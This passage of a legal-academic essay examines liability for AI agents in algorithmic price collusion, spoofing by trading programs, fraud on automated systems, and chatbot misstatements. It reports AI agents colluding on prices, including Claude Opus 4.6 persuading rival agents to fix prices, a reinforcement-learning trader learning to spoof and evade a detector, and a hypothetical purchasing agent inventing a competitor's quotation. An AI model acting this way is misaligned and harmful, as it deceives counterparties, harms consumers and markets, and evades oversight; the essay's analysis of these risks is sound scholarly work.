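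Unlike the Las Vegas guests, the Atlantic City guests in *Cornish-Adebiyi* alleged that the software analysed each casino-hotel's private prices and occupancy together with its competitors', and that every hotel knew this and knew that the others knew it. They also alleged that managers needed a special override to depart from a recommendation, and that Cendyn scored the hotels on how often they used it. In July 2026 the Third Circuit reinstated the complaint, though the guests still have to prove their case. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the two rulings may attract the Supreme Court's attention, although the different allegations explain much of the difference in results.

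On this approach, whether there was a meeting of minds depends on what the hotels' managers understood about the software and each other, so the judges did not have to ask whether the software knew or intended anything. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts that a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss if competitors pooled sensitive private data, and will otherwise fail.

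The court was less convincing about what parallel prices prove. A casino-hotel with empty rooms would normally cut its rates, because guests also gamble. Yet between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy reportedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The judges inferred that each hotel was confident the others would not undercut it, and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation". But software might learn to keep rates high without any understanding among managers. If that can happen, high parallel prices are weaker evidence of a human agreement than they used to be.

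### Can software learn to keep prices high?

The economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated a market in which two sellers repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each seller was a program that used Q-learning, a method that here estimated the long-term profit from each price, given what both sellers had charged in the previous period, and revised its estimates after every result. The programs began by trying prices at random and gradually came to prefer the prices that had earned the most profit. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

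Calvano and his colleagues measured the outcome as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the sellers' average profit, π_N is their profit under ordinary competition and π_M is what they would earn by pricing together as a monopolist. Competition therefore gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. With two sellers, the result was usually between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

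High profits alone might have meant that the programs had not learned that undercutting was profitable. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both prices returned to about their earlier levels. The retaliation almost always made the original cut unprofitable. The threat of such retaliation also keeps the petrol station owners from cutting their prices, and the programs had learned to retaliate by trial and error.

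The experiment shows that such strategies can emerge, but not that they commonly do in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on stable strategies, which would take over a thousand years at one price change a day. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but the software would then compete with rivals that had learned different strategies, in a market where costs and demand kept changing.

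Language models remove the problem of slow learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two versions of their instructions. In every period, an agent saw the results of up to 100 past periods and its own notes. Both versions told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. One added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The agents charged more than the competitive price under both versions, but those without this reminder charged the most and came near monopoly profits.

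An agent's prices tended to follow its rival's earlier prices up and down, which is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. The agents' notes also included concerns about price wars, and the agents set higher prices when the researchers planted such concerns in the notes. The simulation was much simpler than a real retail market, with two sellers using identical models under stable conditions, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the danger as peculiar to Q-learning.

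Attributing the thinking in these notes to the agent's principal may not solve the legal problem. Suppose a laptop supplier's pricing agent writes that it will not undercut a rival because this would start a price war. Even if a court treated the note as the supplier's own thinking, the supplier would still win. Section 1 requires an agreement, so a human manager may lawfully decide against undercutting a rival out of a private fear of a price war.

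Sellers may not even need the threat of punishment to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) analyses two sellers mathematically. The first uses a standard learning algorithm that guarantees it will earn about as much as if it had charged the best single price throughout. The second chooses its pricing with this in mind but never reacts to what the first charges. Neither program contains a threat for a regulator to find, but prices can still end up close to the monopoly level, because the second seller can spread its own prices so that the first earns most by pricing high.

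More recent experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that identical language-model agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when the agents differed in how much they valued future profits, and to 7% when they had different access to data. Adding competitors also broke up the coordination, but using models of different sizes did not. Real competitors differ in many ways at once, so experiments with identical agents probably overstate the risk. But competitors that rent the same model may be unusually alike.

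Agents that can talk to each other are a more obvious danger. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues found that language-model sellers in a simulated market colluded more when they could exchange messages. In 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while running one of several competing simulated vending businesses, had proposed common prices to the other agents and persuaded them to agree. It had been instructed to make money, with no mention of price-fixing.

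If real companies' agents did this, there would be an offer and an acceptance in plain words. The companies could argue that no person knew about the messages. But under the electronic-agent statutes, two programs can form a contract that no person has reviewed, and a company that enforces the bargains its agent makes with suppliers could hardly argue that the agent can't make one with a competitor. A civil court could reasonably find an agreement. A criminal conviction would be harder to justify, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that a criminal antitrust offence requires intent.

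### Evidence from real markets

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent repricing. Profit margins rose at stations that appeared to have adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only once all of them had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the software had weakened competition, but it does not show how the software did so.

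In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination through software raised rents in affected American apartments by about $25 a month. This estimate depends on an economic model of what rents would have been otherwise, and it concerns landlords who shared a vendor, not agents that learned to coordinate independently. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords with the software responded more quickly to market conditions, including by lowering rents in a downturn.

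Sceptics also have theoretical reasons for doubt. Miklós-Thal and Tucker, whose work the Third Circuit cited, showed in 2019 that better predictions of demand can make a cartel less stable, because a seller who foresees a busy period has more to gain by undercutting the others. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* in the hotel litigation argues that subscribing to the same software does not imply an agreement to do anything. The brief is right about agreement, but the software could still be harmful.

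### Changing the meaning of agreement or regulating the software

Some scholars would treat more conduct as agreement. Michal Gal, in *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements* (2019), suggests that certain choices about pricing algorithms could count as plus factors, for instance when a seller deliberately makes its algorithm easy for competitors to read. This would cover people who deliberately coordinate through software without speaking to each other, but not a seller who told an agent to maximise profit without knowing what strategy it would learn. Courts could follow Posner and treat the strategy itself as an agreement, but they would then have to explain why the two petrol station owners had not also agreed.

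The economist Joseph Harrington accepts that existing law does not cover learned coordination. His *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) proposes that courts or regulators examine the code of pricing programs or run them with test inputs, and ban the programs themselves if they reward competitors for high prices and punish them for low ones. This answers Turner's practical objection rather well, because a regulator can test a program and require its owner to change it, even though it can't inspect a petrol station owner's mind or order him to forget his rival's sign. The proposal is less effective against the high prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, which can arise without either program containing a punishment strategy.

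Regulators can instead restrict what goes into the software. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) considers limits on the use of competitors' prices and on how often a firm may change its own. Either limit would make it harder for a firm to respond to a rival's price cut. It would also restrict ordinary competition, because shops need to see and respond to lower prices in order to beat them. The RealPage settlement is narrower because it concerns confidential data, which competitors have less reason to share. Restricting confidential data seems the safer starting point, although the programs in Calvano's experiment reached high prices without it.

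### What California and New York changed

California's AB 325 amended the Cartwright Act, the state's competition statute, effective 1 January 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the bill's definition of a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology, used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The definition is broad enough to cover software that uses only public prices.

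The prohibition is much narrower than the definition. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), it is unlawful to use or distribute such an algorithm "as part of" a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. A plaintiff must therefore still prove an agreement. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have prohibited distributing an algorithm with the intent that others use it to set prices. It would also have applied to some users who knew or should have known certain facts about the algorithm, and "should have known" would have introduced constructive knowledge. The legislature dropped both tests and kept the traditional mental element.

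AB 325 makes two substantial changes. It prohibits coercing another person to adopt a price that a common pricing algorithm recommends, even without a conspiracy. It also makes cases easier to start because, according to GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025), a plaintiff need not allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility of independent action. This will help plaintiffs who cannot know how a vendor's software works until a court orders the vendor to disclose it. They will still lose at trial if the disclosure shows only that the programs learned to avoid price wars.

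New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, covers only rents but goes further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software with a "coordinating function", which means it collects prices or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. If a landlord "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents based on those recommendations, that counts as an unlawful agreement. Vendors are liable if they knowingly or recklessly facilitate an agreement between landlords not to compete.

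The legislature has used deeming for landlords, as the Australian Parliament did for computer decisions, so a renter no longer has to show that landlords committed themselves to a common scheme. The law still has a mental element, but on the most natural reading it is much simpler. It requires that the landlord knew the software coordinated rents in the way the statute describes, or was reckless about whether it did. A landlord who has read the vendor's brochure will usually know that the software does this.

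A landlord who delegates the choice of software might still lack the required mental state. Suppose she tells an AI agent to maximise her rental income and, without her knowledge, it subscribes to a service that pools competitors' data and follows the service's advice. She was reckless only if she was aware of a substantial risk that this would happen. If the agent instead does the work itself by reading other landlords' advertisements, it might count as software with a coordinating function, since New York's statute does not require the prices to be confidential. The statute could then apply to a landlord who shared neither data nor a vendor with anyone, provided she knew how her agent was working.

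It is uncertain whether the law will survive. RealPage has challenged it under the First Amendment, arguing that it restricts free speech by banning advice. Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James* records that in February 2026 the company was opposing the state's request to dismiss the case. Under California's new law, by contrast, two laptop suppliers that independently rented the same AI model and let it follow each other's public prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would not have broken the law without an agreement or coercion.

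## Trading programs, fraud on machines and intent to deceive

Software can place trading orders that give other traders a false idea of supply and demand. One way of doing this is spoofing, which the US Congress made an offence in 2010. Under the statute, as quoted by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, a trader spoofs by placing an order to buy or sell with "the intent to cancel" it before it goes through.

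Whether a cancelled order was lawful depends almost entirely on that intent. Traders constantly cancel orders for lawful reasons, and an order that a trader hoped to fill and then withdrew can look exactly like one he never meant to fill.

### How a jury found intent in a program

Michael Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity at a fixed price on a later date. In 2011 he commissioned two programs that earned him $1.4 million in about ten weeks. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, described one round of trading in copper. Coscia first offered five contracts for sale at 32755, slightly above the market price. He then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand for copper appeared to be growing, and he sold his five contracts at 32755. He then did the reverse, bidding 32750 for five contracts while putting 184 up for sale at 32770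 and then 32765. The price fell, he bought his five contracts, and the program cancelled the large orders. He gained the smallest possible price step on each contract in about two-thirds of a second, and the programs repeated the round tens of thousands of times.

On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled but only 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. The programs cancelled a large order after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when it was partly filled or the small order on the other side was filled. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Coscia replied "That's just how it was programmed" when asked why the large orders had these safeguards and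 the small ones did not.

The jury convicted him, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, Coscia argued that he was no different from other high-frequency traders, who cancel 98% of their orders. Ripple answered that lawful traders want their orders to go through if certain conditions arise. A trader who places a stop-loss order, for instance, wants to sell if the price reaches a certain level. Coscia always meant to cancel his large orders. His programs cancelled them only under three conditions, but those conditions covered nearly everything that could happen to an order, including someone starting to accept it.

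Ripple accepted that direct evidence of a state of mind is rare and held that the jury could infer Coscia's intent from the evidence as a whole. The fill rates showed what the programs reliably did, and Park's testimony showed that a person had asked for it. Even without that testimony, the code would have supported much the same inference, because somebody must have decided to withdraw orders as soon as they began to be filled. A lawyer could also ask Coscia why the programs were designed that way.

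### Agents that learn to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested what happens when nobody has such a plan. He simulated a stock market in which 1,000 other traders relied on private estimates of what the shares were worth. Ten fast traders predicted price movements from the orders waiting on the exchange, so a spoofer could fool them. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a neural network to recognise its behaviour. The network scored each sequence of twenty actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

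He then introduced an agent that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind Calvano's pricing programs. It could buy at once, place orders to buy slightly below the current price, sell, cancel or do nothing. Its only reward was its profit, less a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange. Although nobody showed it how to spoof, its behaviour scored 0.755 on average, close to the 0.842 of a hand-written spoofing policy. It made between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its orders, mainly from the fast traders. A similar agent that could only buy, sell or wait made about $400 a day and scored almost zero.

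Byrd also tried to prevent the spoofing by using the detector to discourage suspicious choices. The agents' detector scores fell below 0.1, but they still made about $20,000 a day. Byrd counts this as profit without spoofing, but it is some forty times what his other honest agents earned, and the fast traders lost about fifty times as much as they did when trading alongside those agents. The guided agents may have learned a kind of spoofing that the detector did not recognise, and Byrd concedes that such guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

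Other simulations provide weaker evidence. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had already modelled spoofing with reinforcement learning. But according to *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), a later version of that work gave the agent the manipulative actions in advance, and the agent learned only when to use them.

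Tsaknaki and colleagues wanted their own agent to find a manipulation for itself, using real trades that it never cancelled. In their simulated market, buying a quantity *v* in one period raises the price permanently by

f(v) = θv^δ,

and selling lowers it by the same formula. They set δ at 0.1, so an order fifteen times as large moves the price only about 1.3 times as much. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything in one order that pushes it down only slightly. After 500 practice rounds, the agent had learned to buy for twenty periods and sell in the twenty-first.

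The design came close to building this strategy in. The agent's reward in each period rose with the amount it bought, up to a point, and it had to finish with no shares. When the researchers reversed the sign of that part of the reward, the agent sold first instead. The strategy made a statistically significant profit only when volatility was fairly low, and not at the level the researchers had estimated from Microsoft's shares.

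*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from several simulations that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". It cites a model that learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market-making, but according to Byrd, the researchers had trained that model to escape a detector. Byrd's experiment does show that spoofing can emerge when an agent seeks profit, is able to cancel its orders, and trades against programs that react to waiting orders. Real markets meet all three conditions, though real traders may be harder to fool.

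### Whether anyone intended to cancel

If a firm honestly sets up Byrd's agent and the agent starts spoofing, the firm never intended to cancel any orders. Recklessness would not be enough to make it liable for spoofing. Byrd quotes CFTC guidance that reckless trading is not spoofing, and King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* notes that even the CFTC's civil cases require intent "beyond recklessness". Congress seems to have excluded recklessness deliberately, because a neighbouring paragraph on trading at the close of the market covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for its orderly operation. The CFTC's general rule against fraud and manipulation, Rule 180.1, does cover recklessness, but it requires a deceptive or manipulative device. The rule would help against a firm that had seen warnings of what its agent might learn.

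A court could look for the intent in the agent itself. Byrd's agent chooses again at every step, and it has no written plan to cancel a large buy order when it places one. It cancels later because cancelling then has the highest estimated profit. But its estimate for placing the order is high because, in training, it usually cancelled such orders in time and profited from the price movement. Whether the agent therefore intends to cancel when it places the order depends on the definition of intent, and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions for this purpose.

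Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer, argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that legal tests for intent fail when applied to neural networks. When a person writes the rules a program follows, those rules are evidence of what that person wanted. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted in training, and its designers may be unable to predict or explain a particular trading order. Their intentions therefore reveal little about the order, and a court cannot find reasons for it by inspecting the network. A firm that intended to deceive might escape liability for lack of evidence, and so might a firm that was careless.

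Bathaee proposed a sliding scale in which courts would keep the ordinary intent tests where people supervise the system or can understand how it works, and relax them where a firm lets an opaque system run on its own. He rejected both detailed transparency rules and strict liability, which he thought would discourage smaller firms from developing AI.

One reply is that human minds are opaque too. The jury inferred Coscia's intent without direct access to his thoughts, and Gervais and Nay would let courts infer an AI system's intent from its conduct in the same way. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can read the network. It is a weaker answer to Bathaee's point about the designers, because the jury relied on a design that Coscia had requested. Identical fill rates from Byrd's agent would be very poor evidence of what its owner wanted, even though they would be good evidence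 of what the agent was doing.

A regulator can also test a program in ways that nobody could test Coscia. It could run the agent in a simulated market where orders cannot be cancelled, and see whether the agent still places them. If the agent stops, the ability to cancel was important to its strategy. That would not prove spoofing, since an honest trader would also place fewer orders if he could never withdraw them. A better test might allow cancellation but remove the traders who react to waiting orders. A spoofer would then have no reason to place the orders, but an honest buyer would still want the shares at that price. Bathaee's claim that the evidence does not exist therefore seems too strong, at least where the firm has kept a copy of the system.

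An owner may also learn more about its agent's conduct while the agent is running. If an exchange warns a firm about its agent's cancellations and the firm leaves the agent running, a court could reasonably infer that the firm now wants those orders. The majority in *Quoine* similarly took into account anything B2C2 learned before each contract was formed. But this inference would not cover orders placed before the warning, and those may already have made a large profit, since Coscia made his $1.4 million in ten weeks.

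### Misleading signals under European law

European Union law avoids much of the difficulty because a regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to cancel an order. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, market manipulation includes placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. The article expressly covers cancelled orders and algorithmic trading. If the buy orders from Byrd's agent were likely to make other traders overestimate demand, the firm could be liable even though it did not know what its agent had learned.

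Purpose matters again in the defence, because a trader escapes liability for misleading signals by establishing legitimate reasons for the order and showing that it followed a market practice the regulator accepts. The trader bears the burden of proof, so a firm that cannot explain its agent's orders cannot rely on the defence, whereas the same ignorance protects it under the American offence.

A test based on signals could also catch innocent traders. A pension fund that places a large order and withdraws it after bad news has given the market a signal that turned out to be wrong. The order was not misleading at the time, because the fund wanted the shares when it placed the order, but that explanation depends on the fund's intention. For an AI agent, a regulator could rely more on patterns, such as whether the agent regularly cancels large orders just after a small order on the other side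 is filled.

The EU requires intent only for the most serious punishments. A 2014 directive requires member states to make serious market manipulation a crime when it is intentional. The Regulation provides for fines on companies, with a maximum of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover. This seems a sensible division for learning agents, because the firm that profits from the misleading orders can be fined without anyone going to prison for a strategy that no person chose.

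### Lying to a machine

Many of the traders Coscia misled were programs. Park understood from Coscia's instructions that he wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms", and Coscia's convictions for commodities fraud and spoofing both stood. Older English offences would have been hard to apply to such victims, because they required the defendant to obtain something "by deception", which meant making someone believe what was false. In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), the court upheld the acquittal of a driver who had left an automatic car park without paying when no attendant was there to deceive. Lawyers came to cite the case for the view that deception needs a human mind.

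The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, reported in 2002 that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind with which to believe anything. Someone who used a stolen card to take cash from a machine still committed theft, because theft does not require deception. But theft does not cover services, so a person who typed false card details into a fully automated website to get a service might have committed no offence.

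The Fraud Act 2006 removed the victim's belief from the offence. Parliament could instead have declared that machines have beliefs for this purpose, much as the Australian Parliament deems a program's output to be an official's decision. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss, even if nobody believes the representation or loses anything. Section 2(5) adds that a person can make a representation by submitting it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human involvement. The government's explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a card machine.

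The Act still requires the person making the representation to know that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. An English prosecutor therefore does not have to show that the machine receiving it believed anything, but must prove that a person made it dishonestly.

### Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers

Two American prosecutions tested how fraud law applies when software pays out the money. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that lends automatically. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to inflate the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He then borrowed other users' cryptocurrency against his inflated holdings, and prosecutors said he did not intend to repay it. A jury convicted him in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and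 commodities manipulation.

In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud and set aside his two commodities convictions (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). The law firm WeirFoulds explains that the commodities charges failed because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the case had too little connection with New York. The firm reads the wire fraud ruling as holding that he could not have made false representations to an automated contract.

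That reading goes further than the judge's reasons, at least as DL News quotes them. Subramanian found that Eisenberg had not said anything untrue. The platform itself had measured the value of his collateral. It had no terms of service, and there was no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged users to repay. He thought the button could just as well have been labelled "access collateral". On this reasoning, Eisenberg would have had the same defence if a human clerk had checked the market price and released the money under the same rules.

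Prosecutors appealed, and in a December 2025 brief they compared Mango's software with the programs banks use to approve loans. The comparison shows that automation should not be a defence, since someone who enters a false salary in a bank's online form has still lied. But it does not answer the judge's point that Eisenberg had entered nothing false. The prosecutors' better argument is that pressing "borrow" implied a promise, because Mango instructed borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep sufficient collateral until they had repaid the loan.

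The ruling also gives only limited support to the idea that anything the code permits is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Subramanian considered Mango's rules only when judging conduct on Mango. He judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by its effect on the wider market.

The victims in the second case were trading bots. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023 on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Pearl (2026), in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*, calls the bots "sandwich bots". When such a bot sees that someone is about to buy a token, it buys the token first, which raises the price that person pays, and sells immediately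 afterwards. The brothers acted as validators, who check groups of transactions, called blocks, and add them to the ledger. They used a bug in the validators' software against the bots, which ended up giving valuable cryptocurrency for nearly worthless tokens.

Prosecutors alleged that the brothers had lied by signing a block's header, a short summary of its contents, as if committing themselves to the block when they intended to alter it. At the 2025 trial, the two sides also argued over the prosecutors' claim that the brothers could be guilty even if they did not know their actions were illegal, DL News reported. That is the normal rule, but prosecutors must still prove an intent to defraud. The jury could not agree on a verdict after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

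Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, finding no evidence of a material misrepresentation. In her view, the prosecutors had disregarded the technical meaning of a signature on a header, which identifies the validator proposing the block so that Ethereum's financial incentives can work. The case also differs from Coscia's in that, as Clarke observed, the brothers' transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*).

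Both judges asked what the defendant's action meant under the system's rules, and neither found anything false in it. Neither acquittal depended on a machine's inability to hold beliefs. Section 2(5) of the Fraud Act would not obviously have changed either result, because an English prosecutor must also identify a false representation.

### The invented quotation

The company's purchasing agent, whose only instruction was to buy laptops for under $900, falsely tells a supplier that a rival has quoted a lower price. The claim is in ordinary words, so its meaning is clear, unlike that of the signals in the two cryptocurrency cases.

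Suppose first that the supplier's salesman reads the message, believes it and gives a discount. If the company had told its agent to mention lower offers whether or not it had any, that instruction would serve as the same kind of evidence as Park's testimony, and a court could easily find an intent to deceive. The actual instruction contains nothing like that. The agent's logs might show that it had invented quotations in forty of its last hundred negotiations. That would be evidence of what the agent does, but it would be evidence of what the company wanted only once someone there had read the logs and let the agent continue.

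A civil claim for deceit can succeed without proof that the maker of a statement knew it was false. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), English law has also treated a false statement as fraudulent if its maker was reckless about whether it was true. A purchasing manager may know that AI agents can invent quotations, but to hold the company liable on that basis, a court would have to treat the agent's words as the company's and combine them with the manager's general knowledge of the risk. The same problem arises under the Fraud Act, although the Act's knowledge requirement is met if the maker knows that the statement "might be" untrue. The newer English offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies to large organisations, does not solve the problem, because it requires a person associated with the organisation to have committed a fraud.

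A rule like the EU's would not depend on any of this, because a made-up lower quote is obviously likely to mislead a seller. The Market Abuse Regulation does not cover laptop sales, but a legislature could write a similar rule for statements in trade.

Now suppose the supplier's own AI agent receives the message and grants the discount. Under section 2(5), it makes no difference that the message went to a machine. American wire fraud does not require that a victim relied on the lie. The defence that worked for Eisenberg is not available, because Mango's software could measure the market price of his collateral, while the supplier's agent could not check a private quotation and had to go by what the buyer's agent told it.

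In a civil claim the supplier must also show that the lie caused its loss, which may be easier when a machine was deceived than when a salesman was. A salesman can only testify about what he would have done without the message, but the supplier can rerun its agent with the sentence about the rival removed, perhaps a hundred times to allow for randomness, and count how often it still gives the discount. If it almost never does, the supplier has good evidence that the false quotation caused the discount, and no one has to decide whether the agent believed anything. The supplier must still show that someone at the buying company knew the quotation was false or was reckless about it.

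## Court rulings on chatbots and AI agents

If the laptop supplier cannot prove that anyone at the buying company knew about the invented quotation, it could claim negligent misrepresentation instead of fraud. This civil wrong covers careless false statements, even if the speaker believed them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger won such a claim over a chatbot's false answer at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

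### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on the same website explaining that the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied in time, and tried for the next few months to get a refund, without success.

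Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading representation. Moffatt also had to prove reasonable reliance on the representation and a resulting loss. None of these requirements depends on what the chatbot, or anyone at the airline, believed about bereavement fares. Rivers found that Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer. He saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages for the difference in fares.

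Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In his view the chatbot was simply part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been no better if the chatbot had been a person, since employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers. A California statute, AB 316, has since barred defendants from using a similar defense, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

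Rivers's finding that the airline was careless is less secure. Air Canada gave no evidence about what sort of program the chatbot was, and Rivers did not discuss how it had been tested. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain why customers should have trusted the other page more than the chatbot. This reasoning comes close to making a company liable for every false answer, however careful it has been. In a mailing-list post a few days later, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada might have done better with evidence of careful testing, although it would have had to explain why the tests missed a contradiction with its own published policy.

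The laptop supplier would find it harder than Moffatt did to establish a duty of care, because courts usually expect two companies bargaining over a price to protect their own interests. But the duty can cover statements made before a contract. Rivers relied on *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), in which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a claim by a man whose employer had carelessly misdescribed his job at the interview. If the supplier did establish a duty, it could probably show carelessness, because the buying company could have set up its agent to mention a rival's quotation only if there was one in its records.

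### ChatGPT's false accusation

A court in Georgia required much more evidence of carelessness in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). The journalist Fred Riehl had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host associated with the group, had embezzled its money. The real lawsuit did not involve him. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

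Cason's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as a statement of fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Riehl knew ChatGPT sometimes invented things and had seen OpenAI's warnings about it. He also knew that the information in the version he was using ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

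Before the ruling, AEI, an American think tank, had warned that if judges accepted this argument, nobody could win a defamation suit against an AI company that printed enough warnings. Cason's reasoning is somewhat narrower, because it depended on Riehl's experience as well as the warnings. An employer who looked up a job applicant and had never known ChatGPT to make a mistake might reasonably believe its output despite the warnings.

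Her second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. American defamation law generally requires at least negligence, and a public figure must prove "actual malice", which does not require spite. According to the ruling, as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters needed clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI either knew the statements were false or "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information. Cason classed him as a public figure because of his large radio audience, but found that he could not prove even negligence.

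Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for any mistake, however hard it had tried to prevent mistakes. Her objection is correct, but releasing a product with a known fault can still be negligent if there is an inexpensive way to reduce the harm. A developer could, for example, stop its chatbot from accusing a named person of a crime unless it can cite a source. Walters lost because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and did not rebut an expert's testimony that OpenAI's efforts were "industry-leading". Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet it.

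Rivers expected the company to explain its conduct, while Cason expected the claimant to show what the company should have done. If they had swapped cases, both claimants might have had different results. Developers hold most of the information about how they test their models, which is a good reason to make them produce it, though a claimant can also hire an expert.

### Knowing that a system makes mistakes

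Actual malice depends on the defendant's subjective state of mind when it published the falsehood. No OpenAI employee knew about the false statement about Walters when ChatGPT generated it, so Cason looked at what the company knew and did about false output in general. She found that OpenAI had gone to "great lengths" to reduce errors and had warned users about those that remained. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, these precautions ruled out any finding that OpenAI knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

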